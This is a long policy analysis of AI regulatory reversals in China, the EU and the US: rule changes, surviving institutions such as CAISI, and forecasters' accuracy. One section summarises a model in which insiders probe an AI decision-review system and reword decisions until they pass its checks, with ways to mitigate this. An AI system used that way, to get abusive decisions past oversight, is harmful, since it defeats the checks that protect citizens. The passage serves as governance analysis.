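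DeepSeek-R1, which a small Chinese company released in January 2025, performed about as well as leading American models. Sheehan and Singer regard the period since then as a test of whether technological confidence or economic strength matters more, because the two had usually moved together before. In 2025 confidence was high but the economy was weak, and first-quarter investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier.

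Zhang agrees with Sheehan and Singer of Carnegie on much of the history, and also cites the economic slump as a reason for the softer rules of 2023. They differ on what would lead China to tighten its rules again. In June 2024 Zhang predicted that Chinese AI regulation would stay very lax until "something really bad happened". Sheehan and Singer thought greater confidence could be enough, even without an accident, but were unsure whether a weak economy would hold China's leaders back.

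The start of the crackdown fits Zhang's account slightly better. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale in a year of only 2.3 per cent growth, although the economy was recovering by that autumn. They had a specific reason to act, because Ant was seeking a technology company's valuation while avoiding the requirements for financial companies. Zhang thinks they feared a bubble.

The 2023 episode supports Sheehan and Singer better than Zhang. The CAC began with a very strict draft when China was weak, as an agency might if it were slow to notice a change in the leaders' priorities, but it corrected the draft in only three months. Public consultation let companies and scholars report problems before the rules applied, which made the long delay in Zhang's model less likely.

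### China's new rules of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Chinese regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content from that September. Some labels must be visible to users, and others go into a file's metadata. The Carnegie Endowment presents the rules as an early sign that control was returning, alongside closer supervision of DeepSeek, some of whose staff reportedly had to surrender their passports. The rules are weak evidence of this, because the CAC had published a draft in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek-R1 was released, and the deepfake rules already required some labels.

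The rules on human-like AI services were a stronger test. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover chatbots that imitate a person to provide sustained emotional interaction. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the main duties. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence or offer minors a virtual partner, and they must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. They also need a security assessment when they launch a service or reach a million registered users.

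These rules suggest that greater confidence can lead to tighter control without a disaster happening first. Regulators were responding to signs of growing dependence on chatbots, including a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent showed signs of dependence. Observers have also linked the rules to worry about China's falling birth rate. Zhang's prediction failed if she meant a single catastrophe, but it may have held if a gradual build-up of harm also counts as something really bad. On that broader reading, it is hard to say what would have disproved it.

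The companies' reaction seems closer to Zhang's model. The rules ban virtual partners only for minors, yet Alibaba's Qianwen ended its companion service for everyone on the day they took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its own two weeks earlier. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data before deleting it. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about €26,000) in a market worth around 50 billion yuan, so the companies were probably more afraid of a suspension or of displeasing the government.

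Neither account predicts dates, and China has had only three changes of era since 2017, too few to rule out other explanations. Still, Sheehan and Singer seem to better explain the direction of policy changes, and Zhang why they are so sudden. Zhang also warns that top policymakers might notice harm from AI too late to reverse or reduce it effectively.

### The EU's AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

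The EU can amend a law only if the Commission proposes a change and both the European Parliament and enough member governments agree to it. Even so, the EU changed its approach to AI several times between 2021 and 2026.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to how people use it, with most duties applying to "high-risk" uses such as hiring or credit decisions. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Parliament and the member governments added such rules after the release of ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 for voluntary codes of conduct instead, but negotiators agreed on binding duties that December. The final Act requires developers to document these models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, is presumed to pose a "systemic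 risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk.

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with its rules due to take effect in stages over three years. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm.

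In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Many duties for high-risk AI systems had been due to start six days later. The table applies this report's definition of a reversal to each step.

| Step | Effect | Type of change |
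|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models added to the draft AI Act, 2023 | New duties for developers | Tightening of a proposal |
| AI Liability Directive withdrawn, 2025 | People harmed by AI do not get the proposed help in court | Failed proposal |
| Omnibus: duties for high-risk uses | Start moves from August 2026 to December 2027 | Delay |
| Omnibus: duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Start moves from August 2027 to August 2028 | Delay |
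| Omnibus: concessions for small companies | Some now extend to mid-sized companies | Dilution |
| Omnibus: sexual images | Bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery from December 2026 | Tightening |
| Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Tightening, scheduled in 2024 |

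None of these steps is a reversal. The high-risk duties are still law, with fixed starting dates 12 or 16 months later than planned. Repeated delays would affect companies almost as much as repeal, but one delay does not show that more will follow. The new bans go beyond the 2024 Act, and the fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The EU has also continued to propose new rules outside the AI Act. On 17 September 2026 the Commission presented the EU KIDS Act, which would stop AI companions available to minors from simulating relationships likely to cause emotional dependence. Roeingh observes that China's rules are broader because they also protect elderly users. This proposal and the new bans mean that the EU was not only deregulating AI in 2026.

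### Why the EU changed course

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, added much authority to the case for simplification. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, he argued that the EU's many overlapping rules were discouraging innovation. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules. Von der Leyen had commissioned his report, and she made competitiveness a priority of her second term. She led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed to delay it.

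Companies and governments also pressed for a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay in November. By then, Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause, and the leaders of France and Germany had asked for the high-risk rules to be delayed by a year.

The official reason for the new dates was more practical. European standards bodies were well behind schedule in writing the technical specifications that companies could follow to show they complied with the Act. Without these, each company would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant. Legislators who supported the Act could accept a delay on these grounds, especially as the duties would otherwise start in August 2026. But the late standards do not explain the withdrawal of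 the liability proposal or the concessions to mid-sized companies.

American trade pressure is the most disputed cause. Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and the Commission announced the withdrawal of the liability proposal on the day that Vance, in Paris, criticised European regulation. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal. The Omnibus does not look much like a concession to Washington, because the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, went ahead on schedule. The EU delayed the high-risk duties, which also affect many European companies. American pressure may have strengthened the case for simplification, but domestic complaints and late standards explain more of what changed.

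Elections also had some effect. Voters moved the Parliament to the right in June 2024, and some member countries changed governments. But no opposition party won power in Brussels with a promise to repeal the AI Act like Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order.

### What European experts expected in 2024

A survey from shortly before this change of course shows what people who worked on European AI policy thought would make the rules last. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a survey run in several rounds to bring out disagreements and policy options. It invited 203 experts, and 29 took part, mostly policymakers, academics and people from think tanks or campaign groups. Twenty-two answered the first round, which opened in April 2024, and 19 answered the second. Participants rated statements about the future for probability and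 desirability.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |
| Strong global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
| Governments will severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies and workers elsewhere | 19% | 5% |

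The experts often thought the policies they found most desirable were unlikely, a pattern Ojanen and colleagues call a "desirability-probability gap". The clearest example in the table is global governance, which most of the panel wanted but few expected.

In the second round, the experts rated the importance of different factors in keeping the AI Act effective as technology changed. Sufficient resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84 per cent calling them somewhat or very important, and updating the Act through secondary legislation ranked second. The EU has promoted technology-neutral definitions, which avoid tying a law to a particular technique, and trial schemes for new products as ways to keep its laws up to date, but both scored lower.

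The panel was largely right about restrictions on large models, but only 19 per cent of its members expected regulation to drive companies away, which was the argument that later persuaded EU leaders to simplify the Act. The low figure may partly reflect who answered, since only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second. The experts also saw amendments mainly as a way to keep the Act up to date, but two years later legislators used one to postpone it.

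Ojanen and colleagues argue that a law's durability depends more on continued political commitment to enforcing it than on careful drafting. The Omnibus partly supports this, because the high-risk rules were delayed when that commitment weakened. But the rules were also delayed because the standards were late, and more commitment in 2025 would not have produced the standards immediately.

### How the swings compare with those in the United States

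The EU moved more slowly than the American governments and removed less. The Chinese case in the table falls between them on speed.

| Change | Time taken | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order, 2025 | One day | Removed a binding reporting duty | None related to AI in the revocation itself |
| Colorado replaces its AI Act, 2026 | 13 days from introduction to signature | Removed the duty of care but kept several consumer rights | A sponsor called the old law "pretty aggressive" |
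| China softens its draft rules on generative AI, 2023 | 90 days from draft to final rules | Dropped duties that had never applied | "Equal emphasis" on development and security |
| EU amends the AI Act, 2026 | 250 days from proposal to entry into force | Delayed some duties, diluted others and added bans | Simplification, competitiveness and late standards |

The EU still acted faster than some observers expected. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* noted that the AI Act had taken over three years to pass and predicted that it would be difficult to amend. Legislators then amended it in just over eight months. However, they changed starting dates and left the law's basic structure in place, which is easier than rewriting it.

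Competition with other countries was part of the reasoning in the United States, the European Union and China. Trump's replacement order aimed at American dominance, Draghi worried about Europe falling behind, and Chinese officials softened their draft after ChatGPT showed how far ahead the Americans were. The same worry led to the repeal of a duty in the United States, a delay in the European Union and a milder set of new duties in China.

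Zhang thinks China's swings more closely resemble American policy towards Chinese technology. A president can act quickly on national security grounds, with little review by the courts. Trump tried to ban the video app TikTok in his first term, but by 2024 he opposed a ban. His later reversals on chip exports follow the same pattern. In Zhang's view, sudden swings come from letting a few people act alone, with or without competitive elections.

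## What remains after a reversal

When the White House decided in 2026 that it wanted to test frontier models, the government already had a body that tested them. The Commerce Department had set it up in the days after Biden signed his order, and it continued under a new name after the order ended. When institutions survive like this, it is hard to describe a reversal as a return to the starting point.

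Hysteresis means that restoring the original conditions does not restore the original state. The term comes from physics, where a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed. Suppose we measure public concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Creating a testing body takes money and votes, so politicians do it only once concern passes 70. Once the body exists, its staff, companies and allied governments come to rely on it, so politicians abolish it only if concern falls below 30. Between 30 and 70, they neither create a body nor abolish an existing one.

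| Year | Concern | Does the body exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No |
| 2 | 75 | Yes, newly created |
| 3 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 | No, just abolished |
| 5 | 50 | No |

Concern is at 50 in years 1, 3 and 5, but the testing body exists only in year 3. A forecaster who knew only the current level of concern could not tell whether the testing body existed.

A delay in closing a body can look like the two-threshold rule for a while. If there were a single threshold of 60 and closing a body took two years, the body would still be open one year after concern fell back to 50, but gone after three. Under the two-threshold rule, it could stay open at 50 indefinitely, so an observer could tell the two apart by waiting.

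Path dependence is broader than hysteresis. If the first testing body closed but left behind methods that made a second one cheaper, politicians might create the second when concern reached 55 instead of 70. The earlier choice would have made the later one more likely.

Hysteresis is hard to prove in politics because the original conditions rarely return. In early 2025, American federal policy on frontier models was roughly where it had been before Biden's order, but AI had become more capable. The AI Safety Institute may have survived because it was hard to abolish, or because officials still wanted it.

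### What survived Executive Order 14110

The table follows seven items that people often associate with Biden's order. "Independent" means that the item did not need the order to exist.

| Item | Connection with the order | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Section 4.2 imposed it | Ended on 20 January 2025 | Lost |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Commerce drafted it to carry out the duty | Never became final | Lost |
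| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce set it up to do much of the order's testing work | Two new names and a narrower remit | Changed |
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | The order required them | Trump's budget office kept the posts | Kept |
| Memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI | The budget office wrote them under the order | New versions replaced them in April 2025 | Changed |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Published nine months before the order, under a 2020 statute | Trump's advisers asked for edits | Independent |
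| Company safety frameworks | Anthropic published its first a month before the order | California now requires large developers to publish one | Independent |

Five items depended on the order, and the two that were lost were the only ones that placed duties on AI developers. The other three concern the government's own staff and purchases. A scenario writer could reasonably assume, then, that a revocation will end duties on companies faster than it ends jobs in government.

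The memoranda show that a replacement can keep much of the original policy. Biden's budget office set separate safeguards for AI that affected people's safety and AI that affected their rights. Trump's merged the two kinds into one category of "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test such systems before using them, assess their effects and provide human oversight, but they no longer had a specific duty to check whether a system treated some groups worse than others. Agencies also kept the post of chief AI officer, though the White House described the officers mainly as advocates for using AI.

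The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI institute, wrote the risk framework as voluntary guidance for any organisation. Congress had authorised the framework, so revoking Biden's order did not affect it. NIST had also written a companion guide on generative AI because of the order, but the revocation did not withdraw that guide. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its action plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

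### The American and British institutes

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick said it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) said that CAISI would stay within the agency and be the industry's main government contact for testing.

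Much of this work was familiar. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had published a joint test of an Anthropic model that covered biological and cyber abilities. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the core mission under a new name, which was a fair reading in June 2025.

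It is less convincing for 2026. In April the centre got a new director, who was fired within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also lost staff and stopped publishing its safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. These details come from an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

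That autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that his order applies only to non-statutory documents but gives officials 60 days to develop a possible new federal definition. A new definition could matter more than the name if Congress later wrote it into law.

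The British institute also changed its name and narrowed its remit, without anyone revoking an order. A Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images.

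The British testing institute now has about $80 million a year and the American centre $10 million, according to the AP's figures. A scenario that recorded only whether each country had a testing body would give Britain and the United States the same score in 2023 and in 2026.

### State laws after the SB 1047 veto

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no institutions remained, but the bill's supporters still had its text and the arguments for it. The experts Newsom had enlisted published their report in June 2025, recommending more transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

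New York's legislature passed a frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, the same month. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to SB 53.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
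|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes, with the full text open to the attorney general | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Means to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
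| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53, but a fine that large required the violation to have caused serious harm or an imminent threat. Both enacted laws require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, but neither lets the state decide before a model's release whether that risk is too high.

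Legislators have since begun to restore one of the missing duties, independent audits. SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, requires frontier developers to have them. California's 2026 laws deal with the auditors. As first drafted, SB 813 let the state approve private bodies that could certify a developer's safety practices, and AB 1405 set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither draft required every frontier developer to hire an auditor, as SB 1047 would have. The laws could still make such a duty easier to introduce later, because recognised auditors would already be available.

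Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 also affected the federal debate in 2026. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released that June used the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and much the same definition of a catastrophe. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Congress might have started from a stricter model, or companies might have fought harder for preemption.

### Losses that a restored policy does not repair

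A president can restore a reporting duty with a signature, but rebuilding a team of experienced testers takes much longer. Suppose a testing body has 40 staff with an average of three years' experience, or 120 years in total. Half of them leave, taking 60 years of experience, and the government replaces them at once with beginners. The staff together gain 40 years of experience each year, so they need 18 months to get back to 120. If nobody had left, they would have had 180 by then.

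The body has returned to its old level after a delay, but it is still 60 years of experience short of where it would have been. That shortfall is usually the more relevant measure for AI because the models the body has to test have also advanced. Some experience does lose value as models change, though, and a good recruit from an AI company might know more about the newest ones than the person who left.

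Senior officials also take knowledge with them when they leave. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross, who had carried out the June order on frontier models, was leaving his post in November 2026. An unnamed source said that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, has held senior cybersecurity jobs at several companies. The White House may therefore have gained technical expertise but lost someone who knew how officials had negotiated the testing programme.

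**Company cooperation** depends partly on whether companies have an alternative to government evaluation. The AP reports that leading developers are now promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access they can limit and whose findings they can ignore. A company used to those terms might give a revived government programme less access than before. So far there is little sign of this at OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

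A gap in the public record can be permanent. If the centre resumed publishing in 2027, it could release the results it had withheld, but it could not run tests it had skipped on a model that its developer had since withdrawn. Nobody could then say how that model compared with the ones before and after it.

Foreign partners had a warning in September 2026, when news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British institute said in a letter published that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's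 Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all.

If the reports were right, Britain regained at least some access within weeks. Even a short delay gives British officials reason to plan for losing access again, for instance by seeking binding agreements with developers, and that caution could last well after access has returned. Narayan also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

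### Did CAISI speed up the 2026 testing programme?

The White House declared its voluntary testing framework final on 3 August 2026, 62 days after Trump signed the June order. By comparison, the AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, 304 days after Biden signed his order. CAISI's existence might have saved about eight months.

The comparison is poor because a finished framework differs from a signed agreement or a completed test. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced the framework without disclosing the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA, which sets the hacking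 threshold, also has its own experts and did not need CAISI's.

An inherited institution can even slow a programme down. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre in about April 2026. A White House official later complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre also lost directors while officials were designing the programme.

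The best evidence that inheritance saves time comes from work on chemistry. In February 2025, soon after Trump revoked Biden's order, the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions published in autumn 2026. The questions measure how much a model could help a novice with work that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

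The test took about 20 months from the announcement of the partnership. If the government had started from nothing in June 2026 and worked at the same pace, it would have had such a test in early 2028. The partnership lasted through two name changes. But the June order does not cover chemistry, so the benchmark does not show that CAISI sped up that programme.

Better evidence would include:

- the dates of the first tests under the framework, and the names of the agencies that ran them;
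- records showing whether testers reused CAISI's staff, software and agreements with companies, or made new ones;
- a comparison between hacking tests, where CAISI had experience, and any tests that it had to develop from scratch;
- the time that governments without a testing body took to go from a decision to a first test.

If the testers reused CAISI's work and its established tests were ready months before the new ones, there would be a strong case that CAISI's survival provided a head start. If the NSA wrote its own tests and negotiated its own access, CAISI's survival probably made little difference. The government could answer much of this question by publishing documents it already has.

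### Inherited institutions put to new uses

An institution that survives a reversal can help safety policy last, but it can also serve a successor with quite different aims. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen call it "conversion" when officials redirect existing rules or institutions to new purposes without replacing them. The chief AI officers are a mild example.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to examine a more serious version, in which governments use AI to make administrative decisions, such as whom to inspect or who qualifies for a benefit. To defend those decisions in court, a government needs standard criteria, records and checks that either pass a proposed action or flag it. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface".

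Suppose a new leader wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the leader has to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. In an agency that relies on AI for its reviews, loyal staff can submit a decision, see why the system flagged it, reword it and try again until it passes. The more decisions go through the same checks, the more useful each lesson becomes. Peterson gives the chance that this kind of abuse succeeds as

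p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

Here x is the share of decisions that go through the system and s is how standardised its checks are. The term μ₀ covers weaknesses that exist without the system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it. Stronger safeguards reduce both μ₀ and η.

Standard checks also make openly illegal acts easier to catch, so they have two opposite effects. The table uses invented values, with x = 0.8, μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 1, and covers the case where an abusive leader has already taken office.

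| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the procedures succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 31% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 50% | 57% |

Some standardisation reduces the total risk, but too much increases it, because by then most open abuse is already hard to get away with. Halving η in the last row would cut the total from 57 to 41 per cent. Peterson suggests doing this by limiting how many versions of a decision officials can submit, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and making bad decisions quicker to challenge and undo. He accepts that clear rules may also shrink the grey area that an abuser exploits. If they shrink it fast enough, the danger in the last row disappears.

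His model also produces something close to hysteresis. A temporary crisis pushes a government to automate more decisions. When the crisis ends, a well-meaning successor repairs the riskiest parts but stops once further repairs no longer seem worthwhile. The pressure has returned to its old level, but the system is still more exposed than it was before the crisis.

Peterson offers no data, and his model does not cover bodies that test other people's AI. It is an imperfect analogy for CAISSI, because the centre does not decide who gets a benefit and companies take part voluntarily. The closest parallel is that officials who control a test can learn which results will cause trouble for a company or the president, and can influence what they publish.

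The AP story describes a fear of this kind. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry, though none of the critics the AP quotes claims to know of a case. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a president is likely to give more money to an agency whose findings are useful to him.

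Secrecy makes the problem harder to check. Peterson wants checks that overseers can inspect but insiders cannot easily learn to exploit. When the framework is unpublished and the threshold is classified, insiders know the rules but most outsiders do not. It makes sense to keep some hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. The government could still show the full results to congressional committees or an inspector general.

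The next president will inherit whatever arrangement is in place in January 2029. Depending on whether they favoured or opposed strict rules, that president could use an informal line to the centre to press for findings against a particular company or to keep findings quiet.

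## How well forecasters anticipated the reversals

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, for example a 70 per cent chance that a governor will veto a bill. If the governor signs it, the forecast was not necessarily a bad one, since it allowed a 30 per cent chance of that. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions, often with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

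Brier score = (p − o)²

p is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the governor vetoes the bill and 0.49 if he signs it. Someone who knows nothing about politics can score 0.25 on every question by answering 50 per cent each time.

In a prediction market, people trade shares in an outcome. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12 per cent, as Polymarket's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* explains. People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and mostly with play money on Manifold. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without any trading.

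### The revocation of Biden's order

Metaculus opened the question *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) on 19 January 2024, a year and a day before Trump revoked Biden's order. Thirty-one forecasters gave an 88.5 per cent chance that someone would revoke or "materially amend" the order before November 2028. That forecast has a Brier score of (0.885 − 1)² = 0.013, close to the perfect score of 0.

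The score is harder to interpret because it is not clear whether the forecasters reached 88.5 per cent before the election of 5 November 2024. That figure would have been surprisingly high before the election, but slightly cautious after Trump won, given his promise. Suppose forecasters gave each party an even chance of winning and thought Trump 95 per cent likely to revoke or amend the order. To reach 88.5 per cent overall, they would also have had to think a Democratic president 82 per cent likely to do so, since 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 82 = 88.5. This is possible, because a Democrat might well have updated the order within four years, and a material amendment would have counted. In that case, the forecast would have partly reflected the chance of a routine update rather than a reversal.

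Kalshi's market *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024) opened on 9 November, four days after the election, too late to test whether anyone foresaw the result. It attracted $38,220 in trades. It paid out if Trump repealed or modified the order before 1 May 2025, so a small amendment would have been enough.

Most of the written predictions also came after the election. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* collects 17 statements about the order's future. Only two date from before the vote, and both are promises by the politicians concerned: Trump's pledge of 2 December 2023 to cancel the order "on day one", and the Republican platform. Another twelve, all from outsiders, date from between the election and the inauguration. Samuel Hammond wrote on 8 November that a day-one repeal was likely, and Oliver Roberts predicted in December that Trump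 would revoke the order in January. The law firm Skadden was more cautious, writing six days before the revocation that Trump "may repeal some or all" of it. The site dates the other three after the revocation, but one of them is in the future tense, so some of the site's dates are probably not when people made the predictions.

Observers could therefore tell what Trump would do once he had won. Before the election, the uncertain part was whether he would win. A forecaster who gave him an even chance of winning, and a 95 per cent chance of revoking the order promptly if he did, would have put a revocation in early 2025 at about 48 per cent. That forecast scores about 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent, even though its reasoning was sound. The 95 per cent forecast of what Trump would do if elected would have scored 0.0025 on its own.

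### The veto of SB 1047

Newsom had made no promise about SB 1047. He had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto the bill, or it would become law without his signature.

The final forecasts on the bill look excellent but are weak evidence of foresight. In Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), 118 forecasters ended at a 1 per cent chance that the bill would become law before 1 October, which scores 0.0001, but the question stayed open until the day after the veto. Polymarket's contract also stayed open after the veto, in case legislators overrode it, and the last shares in the bill becoming law sold for a tenth of a cent. According to Struct (2024), a site that displays Polymarket trades, 519 traders took part and the total volume was $554,000, far more than in any other AI policy market discussed here.

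Earlier forecasts are more useful. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* records a debate among forecasters about a Manifold market that was close to even. One argument for a lower figure was that California governors veto only about 15 per cent of bills. Others replied that this bill was unusual because Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, had publicly opposed it, which one participant believed she had never done before to a state bill by a California Democrat. They also thought Newsom wanted to be president and would not want to offend her or the technology companies. One participant put the chance of a veto at 80 per cent and another at about 60. The second said their bet against the bill was largely "an emotional hedge", meaning that they would at least win something if the bill failed. Bets of this kind move the price without reflecting what the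 bettor expects to happen.

On 17 September Newsom said publicly that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers (Fortune, 2024). About three days later, 35 traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* (2024) put a veto at 77 per cent, a signature at 17 per cent, and the bill becoming law without his signature at 6 per cent. His remarks probably explain some of the rise in the veto forecast from 50 per cent. The 77 per cent forecast scores 0.053, while a forecast based on the 15 per cent average would have scored 0.72.

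The veto is a useful test of whether people can foresee a change of direction without an election, although it was not itself a reversal. Nine days beforehand, forecasters thought a veto was more likely than not, even though they had no promise or change of party to go on.

Forecasters were less sure what California would do next. At the end of January 2025, ten traders in Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* gave a 51 per cent chance of a new law that year, although the terms covered almost any state law focused on AI safety or regulation. Newsom signed SB 53 eight months later, and the market resolved Yes in October. The January forecast has a Brier score of 0.24 and was arguably too low, since Newsom had said in his veto message that California might need to act alone.

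### The 2026 order on model testing

At the start of 2026, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* stood at 37 per cent, but only three people had traded on it. It would resolve yes only if a law or order imposed at least one new safety requirement on private companies because of their models' general capabilities. The voluntary order that Trump signed on 2 June would not meet those terms.

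Polymarket opened a contract on federal review of new models on the evening of 4 May, the day The New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an order for such a review. Traders were therefore responding to a change of course that the press had already reported. The contract required an action by Trump that "creates, authorizes, or directs" a federal process for reviewing or approving the public release of new models. The process could be limited to models with particular capabilities. Kalshi's terms were similar, and an action by a cabinet member would not count.

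The table shows how the implied chances changed. The figures up to 9 May come from Octagon AI (2026), which publishes partly automated market summaries. The figures for 2 and 4 June come from Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026), which displays Polymarket's data. The last figure comes from *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026).

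| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Deadline for an order | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Polymarket | 31 May | 21% |
| 5 May | Kalshi | End of 2026 | Rises from 37% to 66% |
| 6 May | Kalshi | End of 2026 | Falls to 48% |
| About 9 May | Kalshi | 31 May | 18% |
| About 9 May | Kalshi | 30 June | 38% |
| About 9 May | Kalshi | End of 2026 | 55% |
| 17 May | Polymarket | 31 May | 12% |
| 2 June | Polymarket | 30 June | Jumps from 18% to 94% within an hour |
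| 4 June | Polymarket | 30 June | 60% |
| About 17 June | Polymarket | 30 June | 27% |

Kalshi's three prices around 9 May implied an 18 per cent chance of a qualifying order in May, 20 per cent in June, 17 per cent in the rest of 2026, and 45 per cent that none would come that year. Traders therefore thought an order in June was quite possible but would probably not come.

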